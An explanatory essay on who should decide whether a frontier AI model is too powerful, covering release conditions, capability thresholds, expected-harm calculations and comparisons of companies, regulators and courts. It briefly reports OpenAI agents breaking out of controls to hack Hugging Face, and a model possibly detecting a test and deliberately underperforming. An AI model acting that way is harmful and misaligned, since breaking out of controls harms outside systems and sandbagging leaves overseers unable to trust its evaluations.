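# Who should decide when an AI model is too powerful

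## How an AI model comes to be restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, explain a legal contract or a chemical reaction, and, once its developer connects it to the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) places frontier models at the top of a wider class, foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and which other companies build into their own products. The frontier changes fast, and newer models have since overtaken all of the report's examples for March 2025, which included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

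Some of the abilities that make AI models useful also make them dangerous. A model that finds security flaws for a bank's engineers can find the same flaws for a thief. A restriction is any limit that someone places on a model's training, internal use, access or release because of what the model can do. A decider is any person or body with a say in whether to impose a restriction. Until recently, the deciders were almost always the companies that build the models. During 2026, the White House and the European Commission each took a small role in these decisions, and members of the US Congress have drafted bills that would give the US government a larger one.

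### From training to open weights

A developer trains a model by using thousands of specialised chips to process a huge body of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. At this stage, the developer can restrict the training run itself. It can postpone the run, cap its size, pause it when a half-trained version does worryingly well on a test, or leave material such as detailed virology out of the data. The developer can reverse nearly all of this while it holds the only copy of the weights. It can resume a paused run, though this takes extra time and money, and it can delete a finished model.

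A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, often months before anyone outside the company hears of it. They use it to write code and run experiments, sometimes through agents, which are copies of the model that pursue a task by themselves. Restrictions on internal use can specify which employees may run the model, whether it may access the internet, and which of its actions need human approval first. Even when a model is used only internally, its agents can break into other people's systems if the controls on them fail, and switching the agents off doesn't undo the break-in. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

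Theft is the other danger at this stage, because a thief who copies the weights has the model permanently. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic added security measures, including protection against weight theft, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The release condition is the form in which outsiders get the model once the developer lets them have it. Under vetted access, only selected partners can use it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) describes two such arrangements: Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak for its cybersecurity model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut a partner off within minutes. But the partner keeps whatever it has already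 learned from the model, such as a list of unpatched flaws in a popular operating system.

Public access works in the same technical way for far more people: anyone with an account can send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer can refuse certain requests, ban accounts, withhold the model from some countries, or withdraw it. But it can't take back answers the model has already given, and it can't vet millions of users the way it can vet fifty partners. Rivals can also collect the model's answers and train their own models to imitate them, so part of an ability can spread even if the weights never leave the developer's servers.

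When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and anyone with some skill can train it further, including to remove its refusals. If the developer finds a dangerous ability a month later, it can take down its own download page, but it can't restrict the copies already on computers around the world. A decider who is unsure about a model can instead start with vetted access and widen or narrow it depending on what happens, but needs to have judged the model correctly before its weights are published.

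### Five powers inside one decision

Deciding that a model is too powerful involves at least five separate acts, and different bodies can perform them. Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, wants to sell it to the public in a country that has given each of these powers to a different body.

The country's legislature sets the tolerable risk, which is the expected harm a decider will accept in return for a model's benefits. It votes that no model may add more than a one in a thousand chance per year of a cyberattack costing over a billion dollars. The legislators base that figure on how much danger they think their voters should bear in return for better software and medicine, and no experiment could have produced it.

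Nobody can measure such a figure directly in a model, so a standards body translates it into a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a restriction or safeguard is required. Its engineers study past attacks and conclude that the danger starts when a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. They write a test with twenty attempts on a simulated network and set the threshold at three successes.

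An independent auditor then runs an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) on Heron and counts four successes in twenty attempts.

A regulator rules on Heron. The model's result is over the threshold, so the regulator must require some restriction or safeguard, but it chooses which. The developer offers a filter that blocks hacking requests. The regulator's staff get round the filter in an afternoon, so the regulator allows only vetted partners to use Heron.

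A court enforces or reverses the ruling. If the developer sells Heron to the public anyway, the court can fine the developer and order it to stop. The court can also lift the restriction if the developer shows that the regulator misread the evidence.

Any one of these bodies could have changed the outcome alone. If the auditor had allowed Heron one hour per attempt instead of ten, it might have counted only one success, and the regulator would have had nothing to rule on. If the engineers had set the threshold at five successes, Heron would have been cleared for sale with the same four, without any change to the legislature's figure. Whoever does the seemingly technical work of setting a threshold or running a test can therefore raise or lower the tolerable risk without a vote.

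In practice, one company often holds most of these powers at once. It exercises them through a safety framework, a published policy on its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, many leading developers promised to publish such frameworks, and Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have done so. Newman and colleagues, who work on AI risk thresholds at the University of California, Berkeley, describe how Google handled Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in early 2025. Google reported that the model had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks and that later versions might reach the full threshold within months. Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next, which Newman and colleagues call "chilling".

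Laws often use cruder thresholds as well. Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds of computing power or user numbers, which lawmakers use to decide which developers or models a rule covers. A model that exceeds a computing threshold may turn out to be harmless, so somebody must still measure what it can do once the rule applies.

A split like Heron's is plausible. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) outlines a draft bill under which the developer would test, registered outside evaluators would review, and the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to halt a model.

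### The six candidates

Six kinds of body could plausibly claim some or all of the five powers. These categories overlap in everyday speech, so they need careful definitions.

The companies are the developers of frontier models and everyone who answers to them. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, a third-party auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. Only the auditor is outside the company. The committee may be independent of the managers, but it is still part of the company.

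A government is any public body that can compel others by law, whether a legislature, an agency or a court. A regulator is an agency that can permit, forbid or fine. An independent auditor carries out audits, which are outside examinations of a company's models, practices and claims against stated criteria, and reports what it finds. It lacks a regulator's powers, so if a company ignores a damning report, the auditor can do nothing more unless a law or contract allows it to.

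Government agencies also test models, which blurs the line between government and auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on this point. One would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organisations. The evaluators would count as government and the organisations as auditors, even if both ran the same test on the same model.

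A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes the criteria that an auditor later applies. It writes them for a whole industry and doesn't judge individual models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also writes standards, but it is a government agency within the Commerce Department. Newman and colleagues don't assume that cross-industry initiatives, which developers set up among themselves, are independent, because the leading developers supply nearly all of the money.

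Customers are the people and organisations that buy or use a model. They can refuse it or insist on conditions before they sign. The public is everyone whom a model could harm or benefit, whether or not they use it, and it acts through elections, juries, consultations and protest. A hospital that drops an AI supplier after a bad security report acts as a customer. Its patients have no contract to cancel, but they are members of the public because they would suffer if an AI-assisted attack shut down the wards. The same body can have two roles. A ministry that buys a model for its clerks is a customer in that purchase, whatever legal power it has elsewhere.

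### Who holds the powers in late 2026

A developer holds a power over its AI model by default when no law or agreement gives that power to someone else. In both the United States and the European Union, developers still hold most of these powers by default.

| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tolerable risk | Developer | Developer, within a general legal duty to address "systemic risk" |
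| Turning it into a capability threshold | Developer; for cyber abilities, also the director of the National Security Agency | Developer |
| Measuring the model | Developer; government agencies if the developer agrees | Developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| Ruling on the model | Developer; the White House has some informal influence | Developer; the Commission can call for a restriction |
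| Enforcing or reversing the ruling | Developer; agencies and courts under general law | Developer; the Commission, through fines and recalls |

Congress has passed no law that lets the federal government approve or block frontier models, and in early December there was still no clear consensus on what such a law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These categories mostly cover what a developer must document and disclose.

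The main federal exception is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency determines, through a classified process, when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

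The administration may control releases more than its written policy provides for. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, and a White House official replied that it doesn't approve releases. This is weak evidence that the administration has a veto, but CNBC also reported that it had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and in December Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Outsiders have had trouble checking what happens in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

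Signatories of the September accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first review by a board committee by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so a company that missed the dates would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. General law still applies, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

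The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). It has started with milder measures, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents.

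Much of the EU system also depends on developers' reports about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. It urges the Commission to build the capacity to verify them and to use its full powers, up to removing models from the market. Removing a model hosted on a company's servers would work much as it does for any other product. If the company had already published the weights, downloaded copies would remain in use after a recall.

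## What it means for a model to be too powerful

### Capability, risk and verdict

Someone who calls a model too powerful is making three claims: that the model can do certain things, that harm will follow if certain people get hold of it, and that this harm is more than the decision-maker should accept. Tests can show what the model can do. To estimate the risk, someone also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed, and how much harm each success would do. Someone also has to choose how much risk is tolerable.

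A model's capabilities are easier to establish than its risks, but the result still depends on how testers measure them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) relies on a test in which an AI agent must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens had improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A model that fails all ten attempts may therefore succeed for an attacker who can pay for more tokens. Other measures of capability are much less directly related to any particular harm. One is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants to base capability limits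 on it, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Safety engineers define risk by the probability of harm and its severity. In established risk management, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), analysts estimate the risk, which is then compared with criteria set at the start. Setting the criteria first matters because a developer that chooses them after seeing the test results, with a launch date already announced, can pick ones that its model meets.

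### Counting the expected harm

Anterola and colleagues express the risk of misuse as expected harm, the average damage per year. For one kind of attack, the formula is:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The expected harm from each kind of attack is calculated once for a world without AI and once for a world in which attackers can use the model. The second figure may be higher because attacks become more frequent, more likely to succeed or more damaging. The differences for all kinds of attack are added up to give the harm that the model adds under public access. This total is then multiplied by an exposure factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access, much lower for vetted access, and above 1 for open weights, because attackers can alter the model and build it into their own tools.

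Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year to break into mid-sized companies, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline loss is $10 billion a year. A developer then finishes a model called Kestrel. With public access to it, criminals would make 120,000 attempts a year and succeed in 12% of them, raising losses to $14.4 billion. Kestrel would therefore add $4.4 billion a year, which exceeds the country's tolerable risk of $1 billion a year.

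| Release condition | Exposure factor (invented) | Harm added per year | Within the tolerable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | 0.01 | $44 million | Yes |
| Public access with a filter on hacking requests | 0.5 | $2.2 billion | No |
| Public access | 1 | $4.4 billion | No |
| Open weights | 2 | $8.8 billion | No |

Kestrel has the same abilities in every row, but it is too powerful for public access and acceptable for vetted partners. Whether it is too powerful therefore depends on the release condition. It also depends on the tolerable risk. If the country had set that at $5 billion, the developer could have sold Kestrel to everyone, and only open weights would have been unacceptable.

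*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* starts from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It calculates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year under public access, $135.8 billion with open weights and $0.32 billion with vetted access. To keep the added damage under $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

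These figures are much less certain than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, including every exposure factor, and they say the numbers only illustrate the method. For skilled break-ins into company networks, they took a success rate of 60% from the simulated attack. When they instead multiplied estimates for each phase of such an attack, they got 8.4%, and they do not resolve the sevenfold difference. They rely on only one result, that public access exceeds $1 billion even if the true baseline is at the bottom of its range.

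Even that result is weak evidence about Mythos Preview in particular. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and cheap malware. A ceiling of $1 billion would have ruled out public access to older models too. The benchmark is also a poor fit because it comes from a California law about single incidents that cause over $1 billion in damage, whereas the total here covers a year of mostly small crimes.

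Perhaps for this reason, the paper proposes a trigger based on the model's success rate rather than on dollars. A developer would have to adopt stronger safeguards once its model completed the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. The rule uses the lower end of a confidence interval, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the requirement. But with the type of interval the paper specifies, one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero, so a lucky run could still trigger it.

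### What the companies' thresholds name

Each company words its capability thresholds differently. The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compare. It also includes Meta's, taken from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which covers a wider group of companies.

| Company and date of text | What the model must do or cause | What the threshold names |
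|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | A capability |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A capability |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | An outcome |
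| Meta (2025) | Bring about one of three results, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company | An outcome |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No cyber threshold | Nothing |

The OpenAI wording comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had begun to rewrite the framework. OpenAI was still applying the upper threshold in September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its Astra model had met that threshold.

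After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research. Anthropic does address cyber risk in other ways. Jackson and colleagues point out that a separate Anthropic compliance document sorts cyber offences into tiers of risk. Anthropic also limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, although no cyber threshold required it to. But without a cyber threshold, outsiders have no set limit to hold the company to.

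If a threshold names a capability, someone can test for it before release. But the test doesn't show how much harm the model would cause, or whether it adds anything to the tools attackers already have. The threshold may also name the wrong capability. A forum critic observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's lower threshold requires the model to automate attacks, though a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them.

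A threshold that names an outcome is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test a model for "severe scale". Someone at Google has to decide how much harm is severe and then forecast whether the model would cause it. The wording is loose enough that researchers disagree about what kind of threshold it is. Anterola and colleagues class it as an outcome threshold, while Jackson and colleagues list it among the capability thresholds. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold and stay below Google's, even if both companies read their tests correctly.

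Meta's approach combines outcomes and abilities. For each outcome, it describes an attack that would cause it and the ability a model would need, such as solving complex hacking challenges at a professional's level. Testers can then measure that ability and see why it matters. The weak point is the link between the ability and the outcome, since a model might do well on hacking challenges and still fail against a company whose staff are watching their network.

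### Why biological risk has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, but stop before reaching a result because nobody can observe any of the inputs. Police, insurers and security companies see many cyberattacks every year, so researchers can compare their estimates with what happened and correct them. But the modern base rate of sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero. No one has seen how often such a plan succeeds from beginning to end, and the harm from a success is hypothetical. Experts can make careful guesses, but they have no past cases to check them against.

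Tests of the models don't fill the gap, because they mostly measure the early steps of an attack. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, enhance it, turn it into a usable weapon, deliver it and avoid detection. The chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each step. If, for example, an attacker had a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of managing all the laboratory and field work, the overall chance would be 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would double that to 1%, and further advice on planning could not raise it any higher.

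Current models do very well on the planning side. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score around 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. There is less evidence on whole projects. In Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that the company had set as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so both the rise and the dip could be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and deliberately given less help.

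The difficulty of the physical steps offers some reassurance for now, but less than the simple multiplication suggests. An attacker who can't synthesise an agent may be able to take it from a clinical sample, and laboratory automation is reducing the need for skilled handwork. Anterola and colleagues would set a biological threshold by how much a model helps someone obtain, prepare and deliver a weapon, but they found no accepted estimates of that help.

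When a risk hasn't been quantified, the people deciding have to use their judgement, and the risk could still be large. OpenAI, for example, said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" threshold for biology, but treated the model as if it had.

### False clearance and false restriction

Without certainty, whoever decides if a model is too powerful can make two kinds of mistake. They can allow a model that should have been restricted, which harms the public, or restrict one that should have been allowed, which deprives people of software, medicine or protection. Making one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely, so they need to know how bad each would be.

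Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous model is allowed, and *B* the benefit lost if a safe one is restricted. Allowing the model has an expected cost of *pH*. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, because the restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe. Restriction is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

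*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a trade ministry and a security agency study the same model and agree that the probability that it is dangerous, *p*, is 10%, and that the harm would be $20 billion. The ministry thinks a mistaken restriction would cost the economy $5 billion, so it restricts only if *p* is above 5/25, or 20%, and it allows the model. The agency thinks businesses would manage well enough with older models and puts the loss at $1 billion. Its cut-off is 1/21, just under 5%, so it restricts the model. More testing would settle this dispute only if it moved *p* above 20% or below about 5%.

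Under this rule, the expected harm each decider will tolerate depends on the benefit it expects. Allowing the model has an expected harm of $2 billion (10% of $20 billion). The ministry would accept up to $4.5 billion (90% of $5 billion), and the agency would accept up to $0.9 billion.

Some of this disagreement is factual, and economists could study how well businesses manage with older models. But *B* and *H* also depend on value judgments that research can't settle, such as how to weigh a death against a lost sale and whether harm to foreigners counts as much as harm to citizens. The California law that Anterola and colleagues use as a benchmark treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Treating those thresholds as equivalent would value each victim at $20 million. Another legislature could choose a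 different ratio without making a factual mistake.

Deciders may also disagree on *p*. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause severe harm. Under the rule, a loss of $20 billion counts as twenty times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. A decider who especially fears losses a society can't recover from should set *H* higher than the direct damage, and will then restrict a model at a lower *p*.

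Real restrictions are usually partial, which changes the result. Suppose vetted access would prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model and lose only 25% of the benefit from a safe one. On the ministry's figures, that is $18 billion of prevented harm against $1.25 billion of lost benefit, so the cut-off falls from 20% to about 6.5%. The ministry, which would have rejected a ban, should now choose vetted access over public access. Two deciders who would never agree on a ban can therefore agree on a partial restriction.

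### A model that helps defenders and attackers

Cyber abilities help defenders as well as attackers, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledged when it warned about Astra. If whoever decides considers only the attacks a model could enable, almost any good security tool will look too powerful.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation counts only the attacks, and they tested how much this matters. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from phishing, email fraud and common malware, the total under public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, nearly all from skilled break-ins at companies. So their conclusion about public access would fail only if defenders also gained a great deal against skilled intruders.

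The definition of risk can handle this case if harm is a net figure, calculated separately for each release condition. A model might reduce total harm if only vetted defenders can use it, because they find and repair flaws before criminals can look for them, but increase it if the weights are open. A net figure can still hide an unfair exchange. A large bank may repair a flaw within a day, while a rural hospital may take months. If the bank's savings are larger than the hospital's losses, total harm falls even though patients are worse off, and a decider has to judge whether that is tolerable.

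### A model used only inside its company

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model kept inside its company adds almost no harm, because they count only misuse by people, leaks and theft. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the involvement of a criminal customer. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident in discussing the risks of developing and testing models internally.

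The formula can also cover harm that the model's own agents cause. The number of attempts depends on how many agents the company runs and how often they try to get past their limits, and the chance of success depends on the company's controls. By November, OpenAI was assessing research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders as separate stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Before these changes, a model could have been too powerful for research but acceptable for a few vetted customers with better controls.

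Internal use can also be dangerous because of what a model helps to build. If AI systems speed up AI research enough, new dangerous abilities may arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. No one can yet estimate the expected harm from this, so OpenAI and Anthropic base their thresholds on the speed of progress instead. OpenAI's threshold is five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is roughly double the normal pace for a year, if automation is the likely cause. If "several months" means three, both thresholds amount to about one extra year of progress.

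Anterola and colleagues turn this into a common test of whether progress reaches five times the trend for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored about 2.7 times the trend, which is below the threshold. But the test measures the progress that led to Mythos Preview, so it can't include any help with research from the model itself, which didn't exist yet.

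### A model no more dangerous than its rivals

Suppose a company finishes a model that would cause $4 billion of expected harm a year if no comparable model existed, but a rival has already released one just as capable. The new model's absolute risk is $4 billion a year. Its marginal risk is only the harm it adds to a world that already has the rival's model, which could be close to zero. Whether the new model is too powerful depends on which measure is used by whoever decides.

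A good argument for using marginal risk is that if criminals can switch to the rival's model, restricting the new one prevents little harm and still deprives its users of the benefit. In the decision rule, *H* should be the harm that the restriction would prevent, and as *H* approaches zero, the cut-off for *p* approaches 100%. Anthropic moved partly towards this view in 2026. In its first policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause development if it couldn't keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. In the newer policy, it argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

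Judging each model only by the risk it adds can let the total risk keep rising. If ten companies each release a model that adds $0.9 billion to the existing risk, each can claim to be under a limit of $1 billion, but together they have added $9 billion. The first careless release also makes later ones easier to justify. Anthropic's policy offers some protection. The company promises to admit when a model's absolute risk is significant, and if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

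A fixed baseline gives stronger protection, and some thresholds already have one. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 does not change either baseline. Amazon's cyber threshold, by contrast, depends on how much a model adds to other publicly available tools, so each new public model makes it harder for the next one to reach the threshold.

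The right measure depends on what the decider controls. A company can restrict only its own model, so it has a reason to measure how much harm that restriction alone would prevent. A government that can restrict every hosted model in its market can prevent the combined harm, so it would be a mistake for it to accept each company's marginal figure in turn. Even a government would have to treat some models as beyond its control, including open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

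## How to compare deciders that all fail

Any of the six candidates could clear a dangerous model, and any of them could restrict a safe one. If only a body with a clean record could decide, nobody would qualify, and the decision would stay by default with whoever had built the model. Economists and lawyers have met this problem before, and one school among them treats governance as a choice among imperfect controls. The argument runs as follows:

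1. Every available decider errs in predictable ways.
2. Showing that one decider errs is no reason to prefer another until someone has counted the other's errors too.
3. So anyone choosing a decider should compare the candidates with one another, on the same question.

### Real institutions against real institutions

The second premise comes from the economist Harold Demsetz, who was arguing against his colleague Kenneth Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz objected to what he called the nirvana approach, in which people find a gap between a real institution and an ideal one and conclude that the real one is inefficient. But the ideal isn't available, so people can't decide what to do from the gap alone. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. They could still use an ideal as a standard, provided they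 measured every practical option against it.

Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints the key passage, in which Demsetz names three fallacies that tempt users of the nirvana approach. All three are easy to commit in arguments about AI. Someone commits the "grass is greener" fallacy by assuming that a government agency would judge models well because companies judge them badly. Someone commits the "free lunch" fallacy by counting the disasters that a licensing law would prevent but leaving out the delays and the useful models that would never appear. The "people could be different" fallacy is to propose a plan that works only if executives ignore their share price or inspectors never want a job in the industry.

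The legal scholar Neil Komesar made a similar complaint about his own field in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). Lawyers argued at length about which goals the law should pursue, but much less about whether markets, legislatures or courts were best equipped to pursue them. When they did discuss an institution, they usually examined it alone, and Komesar wanted institutions compared with each other. As Skeel explains in *Institutional Choice in an Economic Crisis* (2013), courts may be bad at dealing with product flaws that do a little harm to each of many victims and still be better at it than markets or legislatures, while an institution that handles a problem well may have a rival that would handle it better.

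Komesar's work also supports the first premise by explaining how errors can be predicted from who takes part in a decision. A small group with a lot at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have little at stake mostly won't, so the small group often gets its way. Sometimes a majority instead uses its numbers to push burdens onto a minority. The balance can also shift over time. Before a product injures anyone, its maker has much to lose from regulation and the future victims don't know who they are. After the injury, the victims have strong reason to act. If Komesar is right, legislators considering limits on AI models will hear mainly from developers until an attack shuts down some hospitals, and will then face strong pressure to restrict far more than the attack justifies.

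Deciders need to be compared on the same question, because a developer's skill at testing models can't sensibly be compared with a court's skill at enforcing rulings. The table compares three deciders only on how they rule on finished models. All the figures are invented. Each decider rules on the same 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and clearing a dangerous model costs $20 billion.

| Decider | Dangerous models cleared (of 10) | Safe models restricted (of 90) | Total cost if each false restriction loses $1 billion | Total cost if each loses $5 billion |
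|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 | 2 | $82 billion | $90 billion |
| Agency | 1 | 30 | $50 billion | $170 billion |
| Expert panel | 5 | 40 | $140 billion | $300 billion |

The developer cleared four dangerous models, but that alone doesn't show that the agency should decide instead. On these figures, the agency is the better decider if a false restriction costs $1 billion, but much worse if it costs $5 billion.

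### Private harm against state abuse

The table leaves out the harm a decider can do by abusing its power, which matters a great deal when one of the candidates is a government. That harm is central to *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser, Shleifer and colleagues, 2003), which divides social losses into two kinds. Disorder is the harm that private parties do to each other, such as theft, fraud or monopoly pricing. Dictatorship is harm done by the state or through it, including the seizure of property and milder abuses, such as a regulator helping established firms keep out new ones. A state with more power to prevent disorder also has more power that it can abuse.

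Their main example is a company that sells shares to the public and might lie about its finances. Under market discipline, the company tells the truth because it will want to raise money again. Under private litigation, investors who feel cheated sue. Under regulation, an agency decides what the company must disclose and punishes it for breaking the rules. Under state ownership, the government takes over the sale of shares. Each step gives the state more power, which should reduce the losses from disorder but increase those from dictatorship. A society should therefore keep giving the state more power as long as each extra dollar lost to state abuse prevents more than a dollar of private harm.

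That stopping point varies from place to place and over time. Where government is transparent and the press is free, officials find it harder to abuse extra power, so the society can reasonably give them more. Before the American Civil War, Djankov and colleagues argue, private lawsuits controlled business well enough. Then railroads and large industrial firms grew rich enough to overwhelm injured workers and customers in court, by hiring better lawyers or bribing judges. This inequality made regulation worth its dangers. By the same reasoning, an arrangement that could control AI developers when they were small may fail once they are large.

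More state power doesn't always bring more order. Price controls, for example, can increase both kinds of loss, because officials play favourites and buyers bribe their way past the queues. Nobody has measured these losses for frontier AI, so the framework can't yet show how much power over models a state should have. Djankov and colleagues themselves say the right choice depends on facts about each country and industry. The legal scholar Shaffer (2013) goes further, calling comparative institutional analysis "empty" without evidence of how real institutions behave in particular settings.

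### Objections and replies

The argument is convenient for whoever already holds the power, because a developer can answer any proposal for a licensing agency by listing agencies' past mistakes, and carry on as before. Hazlett, in *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"*, makes Demsetz's charge against people who want to reform competition law. Komesar's advice also leans towards restraint. As Eskridge (2013) summarises it, judges should be slow to intervene where markets or legislatures are coping.

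The current decider is a candidate too, so its errors should be compared with everyone else's. Swire (2013) used Komesar's method to argue that self-regulation was no longer enough to protect privacy on the internet. The comparison is still biased, because the current decider has a record of failures and an untried one has no record. Reformers may assume an untried body would do well, while defenders of the status quo may refuse to consider it. The best available remedy is to examine the most similar existing bodies, such as the agencies that license drugs or aircraft, and ask how their work differs from judging AI models.

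A second difficulty is that the harms may have no common measure. Djankov and colleagues can identify a best choice only because they put both kinds of loss in the same units. There is no agreed way to weigh the damage from a cyberattack against the harm done when officials shut down a company because its founder criticised the president.

The expert panel in the table makes more mistakes of both kinds than either alternative, so it comes last however the two kinds are weighed. Choosing the agency over the developer avoids three false clearances and adds 28 false restrictions, so the agency is better if one false clearance is worse than about nine false restrictions. Legislators still have to judge whether it is, but they don't have to agree on how bad each mistake is on its own. They would find it much harder to weigh political abuse this way, because they can't easily predict how often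 it would happen.

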